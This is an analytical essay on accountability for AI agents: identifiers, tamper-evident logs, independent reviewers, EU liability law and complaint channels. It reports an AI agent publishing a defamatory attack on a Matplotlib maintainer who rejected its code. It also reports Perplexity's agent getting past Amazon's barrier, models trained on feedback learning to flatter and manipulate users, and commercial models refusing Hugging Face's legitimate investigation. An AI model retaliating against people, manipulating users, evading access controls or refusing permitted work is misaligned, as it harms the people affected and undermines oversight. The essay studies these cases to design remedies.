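Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 he turned down a small code change from an account on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and the account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

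The agent's post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read its post but not his reply.

Shambaugh had more evidence than most victims would. The attack was public, GitHub had a record of the agent's activity, and he knew it ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines. Using a method a reader sent him, he worked out that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in, which suggested that nobody was typing. But he still didn't know whose agent it was, so he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. Meanwhile, the agent kept offering code to other projects.

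The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

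Outsiders can't check this account. The operator published the instructions that set the agent's personality, but Shambaugh has no logs beyond the activity on GitHub. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The operator's messages and the model companies' records might show which of these happened, but he doesn't know which companies to ask.

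Shambaugh would qualify to start a review under both the fourth and fifth views, since the post harmed him and he had evidence of it. But neither right would have gotten him an answer until the operator appeared. In the United States, he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub hand over the account's registration details. That costs money, and an account opened for an agent may contain only a disposable email address. He instead told the story publicly, at a great sacrifice of his privacy, as Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* points out.

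### Records made for builders

Better logs would not necessarily have helped him, because companies mostly design logs for the people who build agents. The audit of 63 public sources by Shi and DiFranzo shows the pattern. For each source, they recorded whether a reader could clearly see a given function, see it only in part, or not see it:

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|
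| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A point where someone can stop it before it acts | 6 | 40 |
| A checker that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

The standards were fairly strict. Retrying a failed task did not count as repair, and a feedback form counted as a way to challenge an action only if the source specified who would review the complaint. The only clear case came from general research on making AI open to challenge, not from a description of a working agent. Thirty sources clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users, but they rarely included a procedure for those people.

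These counts come from a purposive sample, since Shi and DiFranzo chose technically detailed sources. One main coder made the judgements, and no second coder tested them. This matters most for the 28 partial cases, several of which a more generous coder might have rated higher. The audit also covers only public documents, and 46 of the 63 are research papers, where writers have little reason to describe a complaints desk. But among the other 17 sources, traces were clear in nine and a way to challenge an action was clear in only one, so the type of document doesn't explain the whole gap.

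### Identifiers that lead to a company

One remedy, proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), is for the deployer to give each running copy of an agent its own identifier. One part of the identifier names the system, and the other names that particular copy, which has its own user and history. The agent sends the identifier with every request to an outside service, such as a mail provider or a bank, and the service stores it with its record of the request. If something goes wrong, the service can use the identifier to contact the deployer, which can look up the user and stop the agent.

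Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates helpers at several AI companies, and each helper's identifier links back to the original agent. When victims complain, the telephone company passes the identifiers to the police, who get a warrant for the AI companies' logs and follow the links to the person behind the calls. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the person anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the identifiers would mainly save time.

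An identifier is useful only if people can trust it. Someone could alter it in transit, invent one and attribute it to a real company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can guard against much of this, but a stolen identifier could still lead to an accusation against an innocent user who lacks the expertise to rebut it. The proposal therefore treats identifiers as leads for investigators and warns against relying on them as the only proof.

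Identifiers would probably not have led Shambaugh to the operator, who ran the agent without a company in between. The 2024 proposal leaves such agents largely to future work. It suggests an automatic service that would issue identifiers to people who run their own agents, and restrictions on agents without one. GitHub could, for instance, limit how often an unidentified agent may post. It would first have to recognise the agent, which is harder when the account imitates a person than when it discloses that it is an agent. The newsletter AI Frontiers points out that someone can also copy an agent, split it or merge it with another, so an identifier has to keep track of the agent's ancestry.

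An identifier need not reveal a name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such an identifier to a car's number plate, which anyone can read while the owner's name stays in a registry. A trusted intermediary would hold the name and release or use it only for a good reason. By contrast, Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* calls for a publicly named "human-of-record" who authorised the agent and must answer for it.

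The intermediary seems the better choice for most agents. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. To get a review, he needed somebody to pass on his complaint and require a reply, which an intermediary could do without publishing the operator's name. The 2025 proposal leaves open who may ask the intermediary to act. If only the police may ask, the intermediary would help Shambaugh only if the police took an interest.

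The registry in Senator Warner's bill would identify companies that offer agents to consumers, but not every agent. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), schemes for identifying agents are at an early stage, and it is too soon to say whether they will work at scale. For now, investigators may depend on luck, as when some of the agents that attacked RubyGems put "oai" in their package names.

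### One email, from complaint to verdict

Suppose the retailer adopts all of this. The email carries the agent's identifier in its technical header and a reference number for that one message at the bottom. Shi and DiFranzo recommend such a number for each consequential action, so that a person can identify the event without asking for the agent's entire history. The customer quotes the number, and the retailer finds the right entry in its log.

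The woman in the delivery notes has no email containing the reference number, so somebody has to send it to her. European data protection law requires a company to tell people about a breach of their data only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk, and the retailer may decide that sending one phone number to one customer does not. The reference number is useful to her only if companies must also notify people of ordinary mistakes.

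Whether the log can then answer the complaint depends on what is in it. Nian and colleagues, whose example the email case extends, set five conditions that a record must meet before a reviewer can reach a sound verdict:

1. The record shows what happened. An entry that reads "email sent" is not enough if it leaves out the text of the email and the notes that the agent had opened.
2. It shows the circumstances. Perhaps a check blocked the first draft, the agent reworded it, and an employee approved the second. Without those steps, a way around the rules looks like a normal message.
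3. It lets the reviewer apply the rule. If the retailer forbids agents to copy personal details out of delivery notes, the log has to show where the phone number came from.
4. It shows the chain of responsibility, from the employee who gave the task to the agent, and from the agent to any tool or other agent it used.
5. It shows whether anyone has changed it. The weakest logs can be edited without a trace. Stronger ones link each entry mathematically to the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain, and the strongest carry a signature that an outsider can verify.

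Because of the third condition, a reviewer may have to answer "undecidable" instead of "complied" or "broke the rule". If the log never records the source of a piece of text, the other entries can't show whether the agent copied it from the delivery notes. By leaving out that one field, a company can make a whole class of complaints impossible to decide, whether or not it meant to.

Leaving fields out of the log saves little time. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing it to a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. However, their conditions apply to rules that a machine can check, such as a ban on copying from the notes, and are less useful for judging whether the agent took reasonable care. They also describe what a reviewer needs to find in the log, but the customer can't open it.

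Gaps in the evidence get worse when several companies' agents share a task. Srinivasan (2026) argues that without a record of what agents passed to each other at each handoff, a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the blame. The woman in the delivery notes would face this problem if the retailer's agent had asked a courier's agent to summarise the delivery.

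### Who reads the log

Since the customer can't open the log, he has to rely on a reviewer who can. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the reviewer's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The first is who controls the reviewer. For the top grade, an outside party must appoint and pay the reviewer, who must also have enforceable access. The second is whether an AI system used for the review shares parts with the agent, such as the underlying model. The third is who could have tampered with the evidence. The review's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

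Shared parts matter because similar systems tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that an agent and the system that checks it each miss a privacy problem 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the problem in 4% of cases. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss it in 12% of cases. If the correlation is complete, both miss it in 20% of cases, so the checker adds nothing. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent opinions.

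In the email case, the retailer might have its compliance staff investigate with a second agent built on the same model, using logs that the AI supplier controls. The staff would get a 1, the second agent a 0 and the logs a 1, so the review would get a 0. If a regulator sent an inspector who read everything by hand, the first two grades would rise to 3, but the review would still get only a 1 because of the logs. That low grade is a useful warning to supporters of the third view, who rely on the regulator's independence. It may also be too harsh, since courts regularly rely on ordinary company records.

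Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal review of this kind would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure comes from a model, not from real reviews. It depends on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. The finding that such a review would catch nothing in half of the categories of fault doesn't depend on those two numbers.

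Even a perfectly secure record may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that had to discard 82 readings of public web addresses because they might be partial. Of these, 74 had stopped exactly at the size limit of the company's software. A valid signature on such a file proves only that nobody has changed the part it contains. If the retailer's log stops a minute before the email, a reviewer can't tell that from the signature, so the record also has to state what it covers.

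### Asking a court for the evidence

A court may be able to order a company to disclose records it refuses to share. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who sues over a defective product must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require it in an understandable form. Trade secrets are protected, but the defendant can't use them as a reason to withhold everything. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

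That presumption gives the rule its force. A company usually benefits from keeping poor logs, because the victim can't prove their case without good ones. Under this rule, a company that hides its records starts out losing on one of the main issues.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive, which has no such rule on evidence, will still govern agents sold earlier. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the new directive against a private company until the national law exists. It will therefore be some time before courts show how much of an agent's log they will order a defendant to disclose.

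The rule would help few of the people in this account. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough, so the woman in the delivery notes could not use it unless the disclosure led to one of the harms it covers. Companies such as Hugging Face can't claim under it either. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the programs that people use to run their own agents.

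The victim also has to find a defendant before asking for an order. Under the directive, a victim who can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU can ask the seller to name one or to name its own supplier. A seller that doesn't do so within a month can itself be liable. A similar rule for agents would suit the email case well, because the retailer would have to name the company behind the agent or take that company's place as defendant.

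The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have let people seek evidence about high-risk AI systems before suing, but withdrew it in 2025. Data protection law offers a cheaper route for some victims. If the woman learns about the email, she can ask the retailer what data it holds about her and who has received it, and the retailer normally has a month to reply. She would learn that her number went out, but not necessarily why the agent sent it.

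### What fuller records cost

Each of these remedies involves keeping more information about people. A log that meets all five conditions would contain the woman's phone number again, in a file that the retailer's engineers, the AI company and perhaps an auditor can open. It would also record how the employee phrased every request, which a manager might want to read for reasons unrelated to the review. Only nine of the 63 sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance.

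Identifiers carry their own risks. Businesses could use them to track an agent across sites, much as they use cookies to track people, and infer its owner's tastes. A government could force a deployer to reveal its users. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity may discourage whistleblowers, even though identifiers are meant to help expose misconduct. For example, an employee sending documents to a regulator would have good reason to avoid using an agent whose identifier could be traced to her.

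One answer is to keep a single record and show each party only the part it needs. In Shi and DiFranzo's version, developers see the detailed steps and errors, and auditors see the permissions and the version of the policy in force. An affected party sees the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. The woman would learn that the agent had sent her number and hours to another customer, but not his name or what he had ordered. Each party's view would carry the same reference number, so a reviewer could match it to the original entry.

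In the email case, the retailer would prepare these versions and could leave out whatever embarrasses it. The method is therefore safe only if a reviewer who doesn't work for the retailer can compare the summary with the full log.

The retailer also has to decide how long to keep the log. If it deletes everything after 30 days and the woman hears about the email after 90, her right to a review is useless because the records are gone. If it keeps everything for ten years, it stores a lot of private information about people who never complained. Shi and DiFranzo suggest retention limits that vary with the kind of action, and a freeze on the relevant records once a dispute begins. The right to trigger a review could then at least stop the deletion on the day a complaint arrives, without anyone having to judge who is right.

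### Agents without an owner

The remedies so far assume that somebody is responsible and can be found. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have considered what to do when nobody is responsible. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains their scheme, which borrows from how medieval English law treated animals. It sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation answers for them. Agents with an owner are Pomeranians if harmless and pit bulls if dangerous, while those without one are foxes if harmless and wolves if dangerous.

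The agents in their fox and wolf examples had owners, but the victims could not see who they were. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock classes the agent that attacked Shambaugh as a fox with no owner. But its operator had come forward five months before the interview, and the agent stopped posting on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Harvard Magazine illustrates the wolf with the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI identified the agents as its own within nine days. Identification is the natural remedy when victims cannot see who owns an agent.

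Agents that really have no owner may still appear. Weinstock describes people who start an agent and forget about it, and chains of agents so long that nobody can trace the last one back to a human instruction. Even these agents run on somebody's computer, and the company that rents out the computer can usually stop them and preserve the records. An agent that paid for its own computing on a network with no central operator would be harder to reach.

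The Harvard group's first proposal is to keep such agents away from anything dangerous. Agents would carry a digital collar stating their owner, permissions and authority. A bank could turn away an agent without one, while a shop might let it browse but not buy. Nobody has to find the owner, so this would work against both foxes and wolves, provided the site can recognise an agent.

Weinstock also suggests treating untraceable agents somewhat like corporations, so that victims could sue them and be compensated from insurance pools or government funds. In the Truthdig article, a bioethicist objects that giving software legal standing invites "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set in motion. An operator who knew a fund would pay might be even less inclined to come forward.

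A compensation fund can work without giving the agent any legal standing. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by motor insurers, compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. A fund for agents could do the same and recover the money if the owner turned up later. The fund would not explain why the agent acted or stop it from acting again, so a platform or computing company would still have to investigate. The victim would also need to show that an agent had caused the harm. Shambaugh, who has studied his attacker more closely than most claims handlers could, still allows a 5% chance that there was no agent.

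## Do open complaint channels bring noise, abuse or timid agents?

If every email from an agent carried a reference number and the name of a responsible company, complaining about the agent would take a minute. Companies and regulators have some reason to fear this, because they might receive more complaints than they can read, or complaints from rivals who want to do damage. Agents might also become too cautious to be useful. The evidence and remedies differ for each of these concerns.

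### When an alarm is worth believing

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, examine when a legislator can learn from a "fire alarm", a complaint from an outsider. In their model, an agency proposes a change, and the legislator must accept or reject it without knowing whether it would improve on current policy. A third party who does know tells the legislator whether it would, but may be lying. In the model, the legislator can have three reasons to believe the third party.

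The first is a shared interest. A third party that wants the same outcome as the legislator has no motive to mislead. The customer who rang the furniture retailer about the email probably wanted the agent to stop leaking phone numbers, as an honest reviewer would.

It also helps if filing a complaint takes some effort, since someone who spends four hours assembling one presumably cares about the result. But the complainant may still want the wrong thing, as when a rival shop would willingly spend those four hours to get the retailer's agent switched off.

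The third reason is the risk of being caught in a lie. Suppose the rival would gain $5,000 from a false complaint but has a 30% chance of being found out and owing $20,000. The expected penalty is $6,000, which is more than the gain, so lying doesn't pay. The reviewer can then give the complaint some weight even though their interests differ.

The legislator can ignore an alarm that meets none of these conditions, but a reviewer who must act on a complaint cannot. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for a right to trigger a review than for a right to report.

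### Complaints that take a minute to write

AI has made the second condition much weaker. A detailed, technical complaint is no longer good evidence that somebody put in some work, because they may have only typed a prompt.

The best-known example comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its volunteers had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since 2019. In a July 2025 blog post, *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. The project received about two reports a week. Three or four members of a seven-person team read each one, and each of them might spend half an hour to three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each, the team uses about 60 hours of volunteers' time for every real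 flaw.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 but kept accepting reports. This removed the financial reason to submit guesses, while researchers could still report real flaws. By that spring, Stenberg said the worthless reports had largely disappeared. Good reports, mostly found with the help of AI, were arriving faster than ever, and the team was as busy as before. It is hard to attribute the improvement entirely to the end of the rewards, because the models had also improved. But a reviewer that had closed its channel in 2025 to avoid the bad reports would have missed the good ones in 2026.

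Public complaint bodies also receive a lot of AI-written text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) analysed more than 680,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes consumers' complaints to banks and other financial companies, and estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text. Shin, Kim and Shin, who also studied the bureau's complaints, found that people who used AI were more likely to get relief from the company, apparently because the AI helped them present their case clearly. Rejecting complaints because AI wrote them would therefore penalise people who write badly, many of whom have a good case. It is fairer to require complainants to identify an act that the reviewer can check, as supporters of the fifth view would.

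Complaint channels can also become overloaded without AI. In 1998 the Los Angeles Police Department began sending every complaint against an officer to its internal affairs division. According to *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast 2021), annual complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 by 2000, and 9,512 were still pending at the end of that year. An officer with an open complaint could not be promoted or transferred, so even a baseless one could hold up a career for a year. The delays also let guilty officers escape punishment, because the city had only a year from discovering misconduct to suspend or dismiss someone. In 2002, 231 cases exceeded that limit.

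In November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints that they considered frivolous. This seems to have stopped much more than frivolous complaints. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 but only 916 in the first half of 2006, although complaints never fell below 5,000 a year. Prendergast also looked at the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, when the department upheld 41 of 2,095 complaints of discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorised force or discourtesy, which mostly come from the public. It upheld 400 of 471 complaints of the kind it makes itself, such as avoidable car crashes, insubordination and failing to qualify in required tests.

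A failed test is easier to prove than a rude remark, so some of that gap is expected. But the department had upheld 159 discourtesy complaints in the first half of 2002, and officers probably did not become so much more polite. The commanders who screened complaints had to consider their own officers' morale, and the memo announcing the change said that morale "should soar".

The evidence on noise supports screening complaints but not closing the channel. Los Angeles also shows that it matters who screens complaints. If the retailer's customer service manager could dismiss any complaint about the retailer's agent as frivolous, the woman in the delivery notes would again have only a right to report.

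### A rival with a real complaint

Most noise comes from people with little at stake, but the people who abuse complaint channels have a lot at stake. The difficult case is a competitor that an agent has actually affected, because its complaint may be both true and self-serving.

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the clearest example so far. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not allow such tools in its online store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and it alleges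 in its complaint that Perplexity got around the barrier within 24 hours by updating the browser.

On 31 October, Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop. Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. In November, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

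In March 2026 federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued, though she considered it a close question. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

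On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's own computer carries them out, and only that browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. The assistant was only a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so in the court's view the user had accessed the site.

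The judges distinguished an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also relied on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that they worried Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals.

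The ruling was narrow. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open claims based on other laws. It also noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against its own users. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users, since the court had decided that they were the ones accessing the site.

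Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December a judge cut some of the new claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

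Amazon is an affected party by any reasonable definition. An agent got past a barrier and used Amazon's store, inside customers' accounts, after Amazon had refused it access. But Amazon also builds its own shopping agents. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that if consumers bought through other companies' agents, those agents could choose other shops, and Amazon would lose sales and advertising revenue. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins (2026), *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

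The two motives are hard to separate even within a single objection. On 20 September Amazon also blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta. Amazon complained, among other things, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account. A customer might miss good recommendations, and Amazon would also lose a chance to influence what the customer buys.

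Other objections are easier to check. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. A reviewer could test both points, whatever Amazon's motives for raising them. Amazon at least claims to follow the rule it wants to impose on others. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, it says its own feature for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

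On Lupia and McCubbins's account, a reviewer shouldn't take Amazon's word for any of this, because its interests differ from the shoppers'. But Amazon is one of the few parties that could have noticed the problem. Shoppers using Comet can't easily see what happens to their passwords, and Perplexity had little reason to advertise a way around Amazon's barrier. If reviewers turned away every complainant with a commercial interest, they would lose some of the best-informed ones.

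Motive should matter more when a reviewer chooses the remedy. Amazon wanted Comet out of its store, which would have resolved Amazon's complaint but also removed a competitor. The appeals court thought such an order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Requiring Comet to identify itself and store passwords safely would have addressed the stronger objections without removing a competitor, though Amazon could then have used that identification to block Comet. Zhang and Xu's certification scheme would prevent that by protecting a certified agent's access.

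The lawsuit has also been a poor way to review the agent's conduct. After thirteen months, the courts have written at length about who "accesses" a website but have not decided whether Comet put anyone's password at risk. A rival's complaint can still raise a question that customers would like answered, which is a reason to hear it, check its evidence independently and deny the rival access to the logs.

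### Officers who drove past

The third fear is that complaints will lead an agent to avoid trouble instead of doing its job. Prendergast's study of the Los Angeles police is mainly about this and starts with a simple model of an officer who sees a suspect.

The officer can ignore the suspect, investigate lawfully, or investigate and use excessive force. The suspect may complain about force, and the victim may complain if the officer does nothing. Even a lawful encounter can escalate or look worse than it was, so an officer who investigates always runs some risk of punishment.

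Suppose an officer gains 2 points from investigating, after allowing for the effort, and loses 100 points if punished. Suppose also that a lawful encounter has a 20% chance of going wrong or looking wrong. If a suspect's complaint then leads to punishment 5% of the time, the expected loss is 1 point (20% of 5% of 100), and the officer investigates. If the department starts taking every complaint seriously and that 5% rises to 50%, the expected loss is 10 points, and the officer doesn't investigate. The same change also greatly increases the expected penalty for excessive force, which was its purpose.

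Complaints from victims could make investigating worthwhile again if an officer who drove past had at least an 8% chance of being punished for it. But victims rarely know whether the police could have done more, so only suspects can complain effectively, and officers learn to leave them alone. In early 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most of the rest were about procedure, such as not fastening a passenger's seat belt.

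To test this, Prendergast compared the ratio of arrests to recorded crimes before and after the two rule changes. The ratio fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002, when every complaint led to an investigation. Residents and the police themselves called the officers' behaviour "drive and wave". After commanders gained the power to dismiss complaints, the ratio returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For more serious crimes, it fell by 29% and recovered about half of that.

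The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the same county, is a useful comparison because its complaint rules did not change. Its ratio of arrests to crimes never moved by more than 4% after 1998, and the ratio was fairly steady at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by city police areas. The police department made the second rule change to clear a backlog and did not publicise it, so a public reaction to a scandal can't easily explain why arrests rose afterwards.

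The size of the effect is less certain. Prendergast compared individual police and sheriff's stations on serious crimes and found that the first change reduced the ratio by about 26%, or by 12% when he gave more weight to common crimes. Homicides in the police department's area rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002 and then fell, while those in the sheriff's area changed little. But homicides had already been falling at different rates in the two areas, and Prendergast adds a caveat to that result.

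The fall in arrests may also have been partly a good thing, if some of the earlier arrests had depended on excessive force. When the rules loosened, recorded use of force rose by more than a third relative to serious crime, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. So restricting complaints brought back policing that residents wanted, along with some that they had complained about. Prendergast does not conclude that the department should have ignored suspects' complaints. He suggests giving more weight to complaints about inaction, and checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers had followed them up. The random checks are what McCubbins and Schwartz call a police patrol, and are meant to correct a bias in the complaints, which they call fire alarms.

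### Models that learn from their users

An AI agent has no promotion to worry about, so complaints can make it timid only if somebody uses them to retrain it or restrict what it can do. In that case, Prendergast's argument applies quite directly. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 requests, does 990 well and gets complaints about the other 10. If customers couldn't object to refusals, an agent that refused all 1,000 would get no complaints, so a developer that trained only on the number of complaints would teach the agent to refuse.

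In practice, users are best placed to object to a model's behaviour, and models have tended to give in to them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

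That model is no longer in use, but other models can have the same problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer that checked a random sample of conversations might miss the manipulation.

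*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied people who asked for advice about their own conduct, including quarrels with someone else. The 11 models tested endorsed the user's actions 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received flattering answers became less willing to repair the quarrel, but they rated the answers more highly and were more inclined to use the model again. The other person in the quarrel could not rate the answers. Like the crime victims in Los Angeles and the woman in the delivery notes, that person is affected by the model's conduct, but their view doesn't reach whoever adjusts it.

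This evidence is a limited guide to trigger rights. A thumbs-down takes a second and goes into training with millions of others, whereas a reviewer examines whether the agent did something wrong. If the reviewer finds that the retailer's agent should not have read the delivery notes, the retailer could remove that one permission without retraining the agent. The danger is greater if a company reacts to the number of complaints before anyone has examined them, or if it tightens an agent's rules so broadly that legitimate work suffers. Hugging Face encountered such rules when commercial models refused to help it investigate the attack on its systems.

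Closing the channel to outsiders would probably make the bias worse, because only the user's displeasure would then count. Screening out weak complaints would help a little, but even well-founded complaints about what the agent did can push it towards doing less if nobody reports what it failed to do. Prendergast points out that when Amazon hears nothing from a customer, the parcel has presumably arrived, but silence from a suspect may mean that the police officer never got out of the car. A company that adjusts its agent in response to complaints therefore also needs to look at tasks the agent refused or abandoned, and to let people complain about those too.

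## How trigger rights can be limited and combined

Any body that takes complaints from the public has to turn some of them away. A stricter filter reduces the time it spends on baseless complaints but also makes it reject more valid ones.

### What a cheap check is worth

Suppose that a review of an agent's conduct costs $400, that the reviewer finds the fault in half of genuine reports, and that finding it averts $20,000 of further harm. Reviewing a genuine report then averts $10,000 of harm on average, so reviewing every report is worthwhile if more than 4% of them are genuine. About 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 identified a real vulnerability, which would have been just above that threshold.

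If only 1% of reports are genuine, reviewing every report costs more than it saves. Out of 1,000 reports, 10 are genuine, and the reviewer finds the fault in five of them. Finding those five faults averts $100,000 of harm, but reviewing all 1,000 reports costs $400,000.

A cheap check before each review can make the process worth its cost. Suppose a clerk spends $5 worth of time on each report, confirming that the email exists, that the agent sent it and that it contains what the complainant says. The check passes 90% of genuine reports and 10% of the others, so 9 genuine reports and 99 others go to review. About 8% of the reviewed reports are now genuine. The checks cost $5,000 and the reviews $43,200, and together they avert $90,000 of harm. With this check, the process averts more harm than it costs as long as at least about one report in 190 is genuine.

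The result depends heavily on what a review costs. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates complaints about UK government departments and the National Health Service (NHS) in England. According to PHSO's *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*, it spent about £41.5 million on salaries and other running costs that year and made 37,454 decisions, or roughly £1,100 per decision, even though three-quarters followed only initial checks. If reviewing an agent cost $1,500, the process would lose money at 1% even with the $5 check.

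The calculation also leaves out whose reports are rejected. A worse check that passed only half of the genuine reports would still be worthwhile, since it would cost $46,600 and avert $50,000 of harm. But it would turn away half the people who were right, and they might have a lot in common. If the clerk insisted on a copy of the email, for example, the check would always pass the furniture retailer's customer and reject the woman in the delivery notes.

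### Going through a politician

Since Parliament created the ombudsman's office in 1967, complaints about government departments have had to come through a Member of Parliament, but complaints about the NHS can go to the ombudsman directly.

The MP filter mainly screens out people who don't know the rule, give up, or would rather not describe their benefits claim to a politician. It doesn't test whether a complaint is true, so a persistent person with a groundless complaint can still get through.

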